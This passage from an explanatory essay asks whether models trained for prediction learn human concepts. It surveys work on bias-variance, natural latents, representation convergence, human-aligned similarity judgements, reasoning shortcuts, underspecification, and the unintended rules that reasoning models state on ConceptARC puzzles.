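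A small example shows why extra parameters can help. A linear model is fit to a single training example whose label is 2 and whose features all equal 1. With one parameter, the only exact fit is w = 2. With two, any pair that adds up to 2 fits exactly, and a common method is to use the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 1 and 1. With four parameters, this method gives 0.5 for each. The sum of squares falls from 4 to 2 to 1. All three models fit the example exactly, but the larger ones have smaller parameters, so their predictions change less when one feature changes.

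Wilson argues that the same thing happens in general. Once many settings of the parameters fit the training data perfectly, the fit can no longer decide between them, and a preference for simple solutions does. He calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that the learner favours some solutions without ruling out the others. He measures simplicity partly by "effective dimensionality", which is

N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

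Each λᵢ measures how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move in one direction, and α sets the scale against which the λs are compared. If the λs are 100, 100 and 0.01, and α is 1, then N is about 1.99, so this three-parameter model behaves more like one with two parameters. The number of parameters can be a poor guide to complexity, and larger networks often have a lower effective dimensionality after training than smaller ones.

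Wilson shows that ordinary polynomials can do this too. He fits a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with each higher power of x, so that training uses the high powers only if the data require them. He compared it with a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial on three problems, averaging over 100 fits. The penalised model matched or beat both at every training-set size. He therefore considers "trade-off" a misnomer, because a model can have low bias and low variance at once.

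Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, reaches a similar conclusion more bluntly. He accepts that the decomposition always holds for squared loss, but says "there's nothing that prevents both terms from being zero". He thinks the usual advice is harmful because it makes people fear models with many parameters. He instead recommends collecting as much data as possible, finding many models that fit the training set exactly, and picking whichever does best on the test set. He admits there's "a lot of magic" in finding those models.

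Recht thinks generalisation theory has mostly given bad advice, while Wilson thinks some decades-old theory explains the new results well. One of Wilson's bounds depends on how many bits it takes to store the trained model. If a model fits in 1,000 bits and is trained on 100,000 examples, its error rate on new data will be at most about 6 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. At 10,000 bits, the margin is about 19 points.

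Neither position supports the analogy with levels of abstraction. If test error keeps falling as models grow, validation will select the largest model available, and there's no minimum in the middle to identify with the human level. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) mentions later work by Belkin and colleagues in which the error curve can have any number of peaks, so there may be several minima.

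Wilson's preference for simplicity looks more promising, because high-level concepts often allow short descriptions. But his bound guarantees only that a short rule that fits the training data will predict well on more data of the same kind. "There is a sofa" may take no more bits than "there is a cat", and the bound is the same for both if cats and sofas always appear together.

### Where human learners fall

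People's tendencies when they generalise from examples needn't match the best predictor for a given dataset. Briscoe and Feldman (2006) tested this in *Conceptual Complexity and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* with two classic psychological theories. According to prototype theories, a person learning a category stores an average of its members and compares new things with that. According to exemplar theories, the person stores the individual examples and compares new things with all of them.

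The prototype model has high bias because it represents every category by a single centre, while the exemplar model has high variance because it can fit almost any arrangement of examples. In both, similarity falls off with distance d as e^(−cd), where c is the sensitivity. At a distance of 1, similarity is about 0.37 if c is 1, and under 0.01 if c is 5. An exemplar model with a high c therefore relies almost entirely on very close matches, while a lower c makes it behave more like a prototype model.

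Thirteen undergraduates at Rutgers University watched ships sail onto a screen and decided whether each was a pirate or friendly. Each ship's flag showed a black rectangle and a white sword, and only the rectangle's width and the sword's angle mattered. The pirates formed between one and five clusters of widths and angles. Every student did 150 trials at each of the five levels of complexity and learned the correct answer after each trial.

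The students did worse as the number of clusters grew. They got about 80% right with two clusters, but were close to guessing with the largest numbers of clusters.

Briscoe and Feldman first adjusted both models to match the students' answers as closely as possible. The models fitted about equally well with one cluster, but the exemplar model fitted clearly better with two or three. At three clusters, its log-likelihood was −80.2, against −95.2 for the prototype model (closer to zero is better). The prototype model fitted worse because it relies on an average, and the average of two separate clusters of pirates is a point between them, where there may be no pirates.

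They then adjusted the models to learn the categories themselves, using only the ships that the students had seen. This time the prototype model learned categories with two or three clusters less well than the students did, and the exemplar model learned those with four or five clusters better than the students did. Briscoe and Feldman concluded that people fall somewhere between the two extremes.

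The exemplar model predicted which ships were pirates better than the students did on the hardest categories, but it was bad at matching how they divided up the ships. The result shows that choosing the model with the best held-out score can mean choosing one that is less like a person. The study was small, and its categories had only two features and no meaning outside the game, so it can't show where people fall on the bias-variance tradeoff for concepts like intent.

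### Stopping early and penalising complexity

The same difficulty arises in value learning, the attempt to have AI systems infer what people want from evidence such as their behaviour. In the simplest version, designers write a model of a person with one part for beliefs and another for values, and tune it until it predicts recorded behaviour well. They then treat whatever the part labelled "values" contains as what the person wants.

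If a model assumes that people are perfectly rational, then buying a lottery ticket or driving without a seatbelt must serve something the person values. Allowing for laziness, bias and short-sightedness makes the model more realistic, but many different sets of values can then explain the same behaviour.

Neural networks offer some hope, because they too have far more freedom than their training data can remove, and they still generalise. Early stopping is one technique that helps. Designers watch the validation error during training and keep the version from the point where it was lowest. Another is regularisation, which means adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

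total loss on the training examples + λ × penalty.

A larger λ gives the penalty more weight. A large network with a suitable penalty can do better than any smaller network without one, so regularisation does more than imitate a smaller model. In principle, a penalty can also favour properties other than accuracy. If the intentional stance is the natural, economical way to predict people, perhaps the right penalty would push a model towards it.

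Models can also learn useful things that nobody trained them for directly. A language model trained only to predict the next word can often answer factual questions, because the right answer is the most likely continuation. Similarly, a system that learns to predict what people say and do might also learn a good model of human values. Designers could then access that model by asking the system questions, without having to find where it is stored.

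These points support the analogy, but only weakly. Early stopping keeps the version with the lowest validation error, and validation error measures prediction. The usual penalties measure things like the size of the parameters, which has no obvious connection with whether a model treats people as having goals. As *Overfitting* points out, a penalty has the most effect when there are few examples, because the training loss outweighs it as the number of examples grows. Even if a penalty favoured "wants tea" over "is in posture 37", enough data could reverse the result.

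A penalty designed to favour the human way of seeing people would be much more complicated. Human ideas about wanting and believing are messy, so designers would probably have to learn the penalty from examples. They would then need a way to check that the learned penalty had captured the right concept, which is the problem they started with.

It is also not enough to add a special component for people to a model that describes everything else in terms of physics. When we think of someone as wanting tea, we also see the kettle as something to fill and the cupboard as something to open, so we understand the whole kitchen in terms of human purposes. A system with this understanding would also have to use it in its own planning. Otherwise, its correct model of what people want would not affect what it did.

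Economy doesn't single out the human view either. People's ideas about psychology have changed over the centuries, and the earlier ones were presumably efficient enough for daily life. For a system with much more memory and computing power than a person, a very different description might be just as economical.

The most pessimistic conclusion is that any model rich enough to learn human values is also rich enough to predict people without using the concepts people use to understand each other. If so, designers could not rely on any model family to learn the right concepts when trained for accuracy alone. They would need evidence about how people understand each other as well as what people do. Nobody has proved the conclusion, and it would matter much less if, as some researchers believe, systems trained for prediction tend to converge on shared concepts anyway.

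### Known mistakes as a guide to the level

One proposal is to get this extra evidence from the mistakes that people recognise in themselves. In a bias called scope neglect, for example, people offer about the same amount of money to save a few thousand birds as to save many more. This is a mistake if they want to save as many birds as possible, but it may not be if they want the pleasant feeling of having helped for as little money as possible.

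A sufficiently detailed account of someone's preferences can make everything they do look rational. People generally agree that scope neglect is a mistake, so the right account must be abstract enough to classify it as one. Similarly, a program that implements a technical standard determines exactly what the computer will do, including any bugs, but we can call them bugs only because the standard is a separate, less detailed description.

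The proposal imagines a learning procedure that takes records of what people did in various situations, along with a level of abstraction between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps every detail. It returns a set of preferences, which may be inconsistent. Two searches then look for preferences that contain all the known biases:

- From the top: start at the most abstract level and move towards more detail, stopping as soon as all the known biases appear.
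- From the bottom: start with every detail and move towards greater abstraction, again stopping as soon as they all appear.

Suppose the biases are all visible only from level 0.3 to level 0.8. The search from the top then stops at 0.8, and the search from the bottom stops at 0.3. The hope is that people's preferences lie between these two levels.

The search from the top may end up with too much detail. Human behaviour is partly random, so if the preferences also have to fit the records exactly, more records will push the search further down, towards 0. The result depends on sample size, as it did in the kitchen. The designers would then want to stop at some simpler level, and the suggestion is to choose it using what they already know about human values, but those values are what they were trying to learn.

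The search from the bottom can stop too soon, because leaving out details can create inconsistencies that aren't real. Suppose someone travels from Bristol to Hull, then from Hull to Manchester, and then from Manchester back to Bristol. If we ignore the dates and treat each trip as showing a preference for the destination over the starting point, their preferences seem circular. With the dates included, they may just have had appointments in different cities at different times. A search that identifies a bias only by its general pattern might wrongly count this apparent inconsistency as one.

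Both searches also depend on a correct list of biases. A strange choice might be a mistake, or the observers might have misunderstood what the person wants, and it may be impossible to tell which from the behaviour alone. Even a perfect list can rule out levels so detailed that every mistake disappears, but it gives much less protection against levels that are too abstract. To guard against those, designers might look for preferences that people are known to hold consistently, but it isn't clear what pattern would identify them.

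## Does training for prediction lead to human concepts anyway?

A model can predict well without human concepts, but training for prediction may still produce them. Some summaries of the world may be so useful that nearly any efficient predictor will learn them. If everyday concepts are among those summaries, a good score on held-out data is indirect evidence that a model has learned them.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

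John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of a system's details but keeps what matters for predicting the rest of the world. For example, an astronomer working out a planet's orbit can treat the star as a single point with a mass, and the same summary works for any other planet around that star.

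The hypothesis makes three claims: most physical systems have short summaries like these, a wide range of learning systems find the same ones, and people's ordinary concepts are among them. Some of these claims could be true without the others. If only the last were false, different models would learn the same summaries, but these wouldn't match people's ordinary concepts.

Language gives some reason for optimism. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too few to pick out one set of objects from all possible sets, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they hear the word.

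### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell wanted a guarantee that one agent's concepts will translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. When can Alice be sure that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's is? The answer is that hers must be a natural latent, which is a variable Λ that meets two conditions:

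- Mediation: once we know Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part is enough by itself to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed box comes close to meeting both conditions. Someone can measure it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas. Once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one chunk from the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in a distant chunk.

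For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the two cases are equally likely. The chance of two heads in a row is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%. It would be 25% if the tosses were independent, so the first toss is evidence about the second. But the coin's bias mediates between the tosses, because once we know, for example, that this is the 90% coin, the chance of heads on the second toss is 90% whatever happened on the first.

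Recovering the bias takes a batch of tosses rather than just one. Our uncertainty about which coin we have starts at 1 bit, then falls to about 0.47 bits after one toss and, on average, to about 0.04 bits after five. If we treat two batches of five tosses as the two parts, the bias is very nearly a natural latent.

Other variables meet only one condition. "The bias and the result of the third toss" mediates between the batches, but nobody could recover the third toss from the second batch. "This object is a coin" is obvious from either batch, but it doesn't explain why many heads in one batch tends to go with many heads in the other.

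The guarantee holds because, if Bob's variable mediates, all the information that the two parts share must pass through it. Alice's natural latent can be read from either part alone, so it is shared information, and Bob's variable must contain it. The converse also holds, because Bob could use a complete record of either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. Alice's variable can be worked out from either record alone only if each part determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

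The result still holds with small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

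### From a held-out score to a concept

The optimistic argument assumes that some human concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, and that a model predicts those parts as well as possible. If the model's internal variables account for the whole connection between the parts, they determine the concept. Nobody needs to have labelled the concept, so the argument could in principle apply to something like intent.

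Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why a model might represent a natural latent directly. A natural latent is the smallest summary that mediates between the parts, so it suits a system that can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest summary that can be recovered from every part, so it is useful to a system that must work with missing inputs. They present this as an intuition and haven't proved it.

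Without that extra step, the theorem guarantees little. Bob's complete record of one chunk of gas determines the temperature, but someone would still have to calculate it. A model could likewise satisfy the theorem without containing anything a simple reader would recognise as the concept. Natural latents also don't always exist, and the theorem assumes that the agents already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts.

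The theorem also doesn't solve the problem of cats and sofas. When the two always appear together, each can be inferred from the other, so the theorem treats them as the same variable. The optimistic view depends on the training data being varied enough to separate them, which is more plausible for a model trained on much of the internet than for one trained on a single collection of photographs.

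### Do models converge?

If the hypothesis is right, separately trained models should have similar internal representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such models increasingly do. They proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's ideal reality behind appearances.

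The main measure compares which items have similar activations in each of two models. Researchers give both models the same items and, for each item, list the ten others with the most similar activations in each model. If three of the ten appear in both lists, the item's score is 0.3. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model photographs and the language model their captions.

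Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weaker ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also resembled vision models more. They suggested that this happens because few representations work for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to reach the best one, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

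The agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether this was high or low. Two unrelated representations would score about 0.01 with 1,024 items and lists of ten, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. The researchers also mentioned limits that matter for human concepts: it is hard to see how a photograph could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and models may look alike partly because their designers are all trying to imitate human reasoning.

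*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more similar to each other for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some similarity measures give higher scores when the lists of activations are longer, even if the numbers are random. Researchers also tend to compare every pair of layers from the two models and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by chance.

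To correct for both effects, they shuffled the items so that captions no longer went with their photographs, and found the best match again. They repeated this many times and set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. For example, if that threshold is 0.30, a raw score of 0.44 becomes (0.44 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On linear CKA, a popular measure that depends on how similar each item is to every other, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On Procrustes distance, another such measure, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but on the neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are increasingly alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items. They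 say that this "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that this comparison had mixed up two differences. The neighbour measure covers only small groups of items, and it ignores exact distances. To separate these, they connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counted how many links two models shared. This covers the whole collection but still ignores distances. Agreement on this measure remained after the correction and generally rose with model size. It weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. The shared structure therefore seems to extend beyond close neighbours.

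Researchers agree less about what this structure means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a better account of what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake spurious correlations for shared knowledge of reality. Two copies of the sofa-only network would agree perfectly, and models trained on similar photographs could also share a shortcut. Convergence is also incomplete. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that networks trained from different random starting points still differ measurably.

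### Comparing a model's categories with people's

A more direct test compares models with people. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) check whether a model's uncertainty fits a hierarchy of concepts that people have drawn up. In one case they used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups. For each photograph, they added up the probabilities that an image classifier gave to the classes in each group.

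They describe three photographs for which the classifier split its probability roughly 60/20/20 between three classes. For one, all three classes were kinds of tree, so nearly all the probability was on the photograph showing a tree, and only the species was uncertain. For another, the classes came from three unrelated groups, and the only obvious connection was that elephants and mushrooms are both grey.

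Their three metrics summarise such patterns over many inputs:

- Abstraction match is the average fall in entropy, −Σ p log p, when we move up a level. A 60/20/20 split has an entropy of 1.37 bits. For the tree, this falls to 0 at the level of groups, so the match is 1.37. For the photograph with unrelated groups, it doesn't fall, so the match is 0.
- Concept co-confusion measures how evenly a model divides its probability between two concepts, as a fraction of the maximum entropy for a pair. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 score 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.47.
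- Subgraph preference is the share of inputs on which the highest value in one part of the hierarchy exceeds the highest value in another. It can show, for instance, whether a language model prefers specific job titles to general ones.

Most of the classifier's mistakes didn't fit the hierarchy. The classifier often grouped things by visual features such as colour, whereas the hierarchy groups them by biology or use.

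A model can use human concepts and still fit the hierarchy poorly. For the remaining photograph, the classifier split its probability among shark, whale and dolphin. The hierarchy puts sharks with the fish and whales and dolphins with the aquatic mammals, but "large sea animals" is also a human category. The method also depends on a model confusing the things it treats as similar, so a model that was always certain would have an abstraction match of zero, whatever concepts it used.

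### Coarse and fine judgements of similarity

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people's judgements instead of a fixed hierarchy. In the test, a person picks the odd one out of three pictures. For a model, the researchers find the two pictures that produce the most similar activations and count the third as its choice. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time.

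Researchers collected new human judgements at three levels. Coarse questions compare things from broadly different categories, fine questions compare things within one category, and class-boundary questions show two pictures of one class and one of another. The researchers tested a range of vision models before and after training them to match human judgements.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Agreement between people |
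|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Models can score higher than the agreement between people because the correct answer is the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

The "before" column is evidence against a strong version of the optimistic view. Image classifiers did very well at class boundaries, which is close to what they had learned to do, but one of them was barely above chance on coarse questions. Its activations for lizards were close to those for some plants and fruits, apparently because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models but fell well short of the retrained ones.

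Muttenthaler and colleagues began the retraining with 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from 12,340 people, covering pictures of 1,854 objects. They used these to adjust a "teacher" model, used that model to judge about ten million sets of three new pictures, and trained the other models on its judgements. The retrained models also performed better on unfamiliar images. When they had to learn each class from a single example, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases.

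Training for prediction had therefore not been enough, and the model also needed evidence about how people see things. But the researchers adjusted the teacher's representation only by a linear transformation and a shift, which can stretch, rotate and recombine what is in the activations but can't compute complicated new features from them. Much of the information needed for human-like judgements must already have been there, but weighted wrongly. This supports the weaker claim that predictors learn much of the information behind human concepts but need people to supply the organisation.

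### Culture, values and intentions

If concepts depend on experience, there may be no single set for models to converge on. People who have never seen snow probably have no concept of it, and navigators in different cultures have described the sea in quite different ways. Muttenthaler and colleagues accept that similarity judgements may vary between cultures, so a model that matches their participants' judgements may not match everyone's.

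Defenders of the hypothesis reply that people who move somewhere snowy soon recognise snow as a kind of thing. On this view, the environment makes a limited number of abstractions useful, and culture affects which ones people use. There would then be no single natural set of concepts, but designers could still hope to find the human ones among a manageable number of candidates.

A model trained on much more data than any person sees might also replace human concepts with new ones, as physicists replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's. The theorem implies that if the old concepts were natural latents and the new theory explains the same connections, the old concepts can still be worked out from the new ones.

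The redundancy condition is harder to meet for values and intentions than for objects such as trees. Almost any branch of an oak shows that it is an oak. Some intentions are also easy to detect. If someone is training for a marathon, their diary, diet and shoes may all reveal it. But a person who intends to deceive tries to behave as an honest person would most of the time. If they succeed, an ordinary hour of their behaviour doesn't reveal the intention, so redundancy fails over those hours and the theorem doesn't guarantee that another observer's model will contain the intention.

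Wentworth thinks the things people value are very likely natural abstractions, but he is less certain about human values themselves. Learning those abstractions would still be useful, since a system can't pursue or protect something it can't represent. But the abstractions wouldn't specify how much people care about each thing or what they would give up for it.

### The pointers problem

Even if a model has the right concept, designers still have to connect it to what the model does. Wentworth calls a version of this the pointers problem. People care about things as they appear in their own picture of the world, and many of those things are latent variables. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't just want the friend to say so. To give an AI system the same aim, designers would have to point to whatever variable in the system's model corresponds to the friend's happiness.

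A model that predicts people well will probably represent both "is happy" and "says they are happy". Suppose designers train an output to indicate whether a friend is happy, using the friend's own reports as labels, and 5% of those reports are false because the friend is being polite. An output based on what the friend says would score 100% on held-out data, while one based on how the friend feels would score 95%. Validation would favour the wrong variable, which is possible only because the model represents both. The model might also represent happiness but not use it for this output, just as an image classifier might represent cats but base its "cat" label on the sofa in the picture.

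Optimists reply that natural abstractions make it much easier to point to the right concept. If there are only 1,000 plausible candidates and each yes-or-no label rules out half of those that remain, ten labels are enough to find the right one, and twenty are enough for a million candidates. This may be how babies learn words so quickly.

However, a labeled example can rule out a candidate concept only if the candidates disagree about it. Even ten thousand honest reports wouldn't distinguish "is happy" from "says they are happy", because both fit every honest report. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who share natural latents still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which latents. Here, the designers would need examples of friends who hide their feelings, and some way of knowing how those friends really felt.

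## Can behavioural tests show which concept a model uses?

In a behavioural test, researchers choose a model's inputs and examine only its outputs. They can include inputs from outside the training distribution, such as cats on lawns, or friends who say they are happy but aren't. A concept and its proxy imply different answers for these inputs, so the model's answers may show which one it uses.

### Reasoning shortcuts

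Researchers can prove how misleading accuracy can be when a system's concepts are explicitly named. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network turns an input such as a photograph into a few named concepts, and fixed logical rules determine the answer from them. Designers usually have labels only for the answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as an unintended way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training labels as well as possible.

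Suppose a network reads two handwritten binary digits, and the rule computes their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Digits on the page | Network's reading | XOR of the reading | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

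The label accuracy is 100% and the concept accuracy is 0%. More data can't help, because these are the only four pairs and both readings give the same label for each. This happens in practice too. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), a system called DeepProbLog learned shortcuts on a version of the task with three digits, where swapping 0 and 1 in any two of the digits leaves the answer unchanged.

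Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the readings that fit. Let g be the true concepts behind an input, α(g) the network's reading of them, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. A reading fits if

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g in the training data. The intended reading always passes, and any other reading that passes is a shortcut.

The table below applies this to the two digits. "Together" means one network takes both digits as input and can map each pair to any output. "Separately" means the same small network processes one digit at a time.

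| What the designers require | Readings that fit, together | Readings that fit, separately |
|---|---|---|
| Correct XOR | 16 | 2 |
| Correct XOR, and different inputs get different readings | 4 | 2 |
| Correct XOR and correct AND | 4 | 1 |
| Correct XOR, and one digit labelled in one of the four pairs | 8 | 1 |
| Correct XOR, and one digit labelled in each of the four pairs | 1 | 1 |

The first count is 2⁴ = 16 because each of the four pairs has two readings with the right XOR. Reading the digits separately leaves only the intended reading and the swap. Adding a second task, AND, rules out the swap, because AND is 1 only when both digits are 1, but with the swap the rule would give 1 only when both are 0.

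Some extra requirements do not rule out the swap. Requiring the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts forces it to give different inputs different readings, but the swap still passes because it loses no information. Adding a second task of deciding whether the digits match would not help either, since the answer is always the opposite of XOR.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if the label is the difference between two numbers modulo 4, a network could add 1 to every number it reads without changing any label. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out that softening the rules usually leaves the best solutions unchanged, including the unintended ones.

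A shortcut can do harm when designers reuse the learned concepts in a different task. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network outputs "red light" for both, the car still stops whenever it should. The designers then put the same network in an emergency vehicle that may ignore red lights if nobody is on the road. The vehicle drives on when there is a pedestrian, because the network classes the pedestrian as a red light. A proof that the vehicle always stops for "pedestrian" wouldn't prevent this, because it would be about a variable with that name, which the network doesn't set when it sees a pedestrian.

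The overview lists many remedies, including extra tasks and labels for some of the concepts, but says that finding effective ones without costly annotation is still an open problem.

### Shortcuts in ordinary networks

Ordinary image classifiers and language models have no variable named "pedestrian", so researchers can't count their possible readings like this, but they can still change the inputs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes, they found that it had learned the positions.

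One could blame the training data here, because it made position a perfect proxy for shape. But D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the outcome can also depend on chance. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about the same on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

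An epidemic is a simple example. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Suppose the data show growth of 0.2 per day. Both β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 fit. In the standard equations, the first pair implies that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 48%. Held-out data from the same early weeks can't show which pair is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious could.

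D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in neural networks. They trained one design many times, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the starting parameters. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check a particular behaviour.

For images, they trained 50 copies of a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. More training data reduced the problem but did not remove it. A larger model that had first learned from a much bigger collection of images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, with a standard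 deviation of 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

For language, the researchers trained five copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, and adapted each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. For the stress test, they compared each model's ratings for pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its ratings for the same pairs with "man" in place of "woman". A model that ignored gender would show no difference. In some models, the difference correlated at about 0.3 with the percentage of each profession's workers who are women, and in others at about 0.7. The models did the task about equally well, but some relied on stereotypes much more than others.

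A fall in average accuracy may show only that the new inputs are harder, since pixelation destroys information. A large spread between copies shows that training did not determine something that matters for the new inputs. But comparing copies wouldn't expose a shortcut that they all shared. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious patches. Those marks reflect a doctor's judgement, so using them improves the held-out score, and every copy would probably learn to use them and fail in the same way.

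### Right answers from unintended rules

These models are small and old by current standards, and the same thing may not happen with large language models that can explain their answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models from the first half of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

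The test was ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

The models received the grids either as images or as text, with each colour written as a number from 0 to 9. They had to produce the new grid and state the rule in words. The human results came from an earlier study, in which people saw the puzzles as images. Given the grids as text, o3 got 77.1% of them right, compared with 73.0% for people. Judged by accuracy alone, o3 understood the concepts slightly better than people did.

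The researchers then graded the rules by hand. They counted a rule as intended if it captured the abstraction that the puzzle's designers had in mind, as unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and as incorrect if it didn't fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the arbitrary numbers that stood for the colours, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

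The table gives the shares among correct grids only. "Python" means that the model could write and run code.

| | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3, text, Python | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text, Python | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
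| Claude Sonnet 4, text, Python | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

If we leave out the human rules that nobody could classify, 91.1% of the rest were intended, well above any of the models. Applying that figure to all the human rules assumes that the unclassifiable ones were like the others. If they were all shortcuts, the human share would be 74.0%, barely above o3 and Gemini and below Claude. There is good evidence that people use the intended concepts more often than the models do, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

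The unintended rules were also less reliable, although both kinds of rule fitted the demonstrations. Without Python, o3 produced a correct grid about 97% of the time when it gave an intended rule and about 61% of the time when it gave an unintended one. These percentages come from combining the shares for correct and incorrect grids. The test grids therefore exposed many of the shortcuts, but more than half still led to a correct answer.

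A model might not have used its stated rule to solve the puzzle. The researchers compared each rule with the grid the model gave with it. In the text condition with Python, the two matched in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the answers, but it can't show that the model followed the rule, because a shortcut and the intended rule often produce the same grid.

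The model may not use one fixed method, either. When the researchers ran a sample of 48 test grids three times, the model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. Classifying the rules also took some judgement. Four annotators independently classified 192 of them, and pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time.

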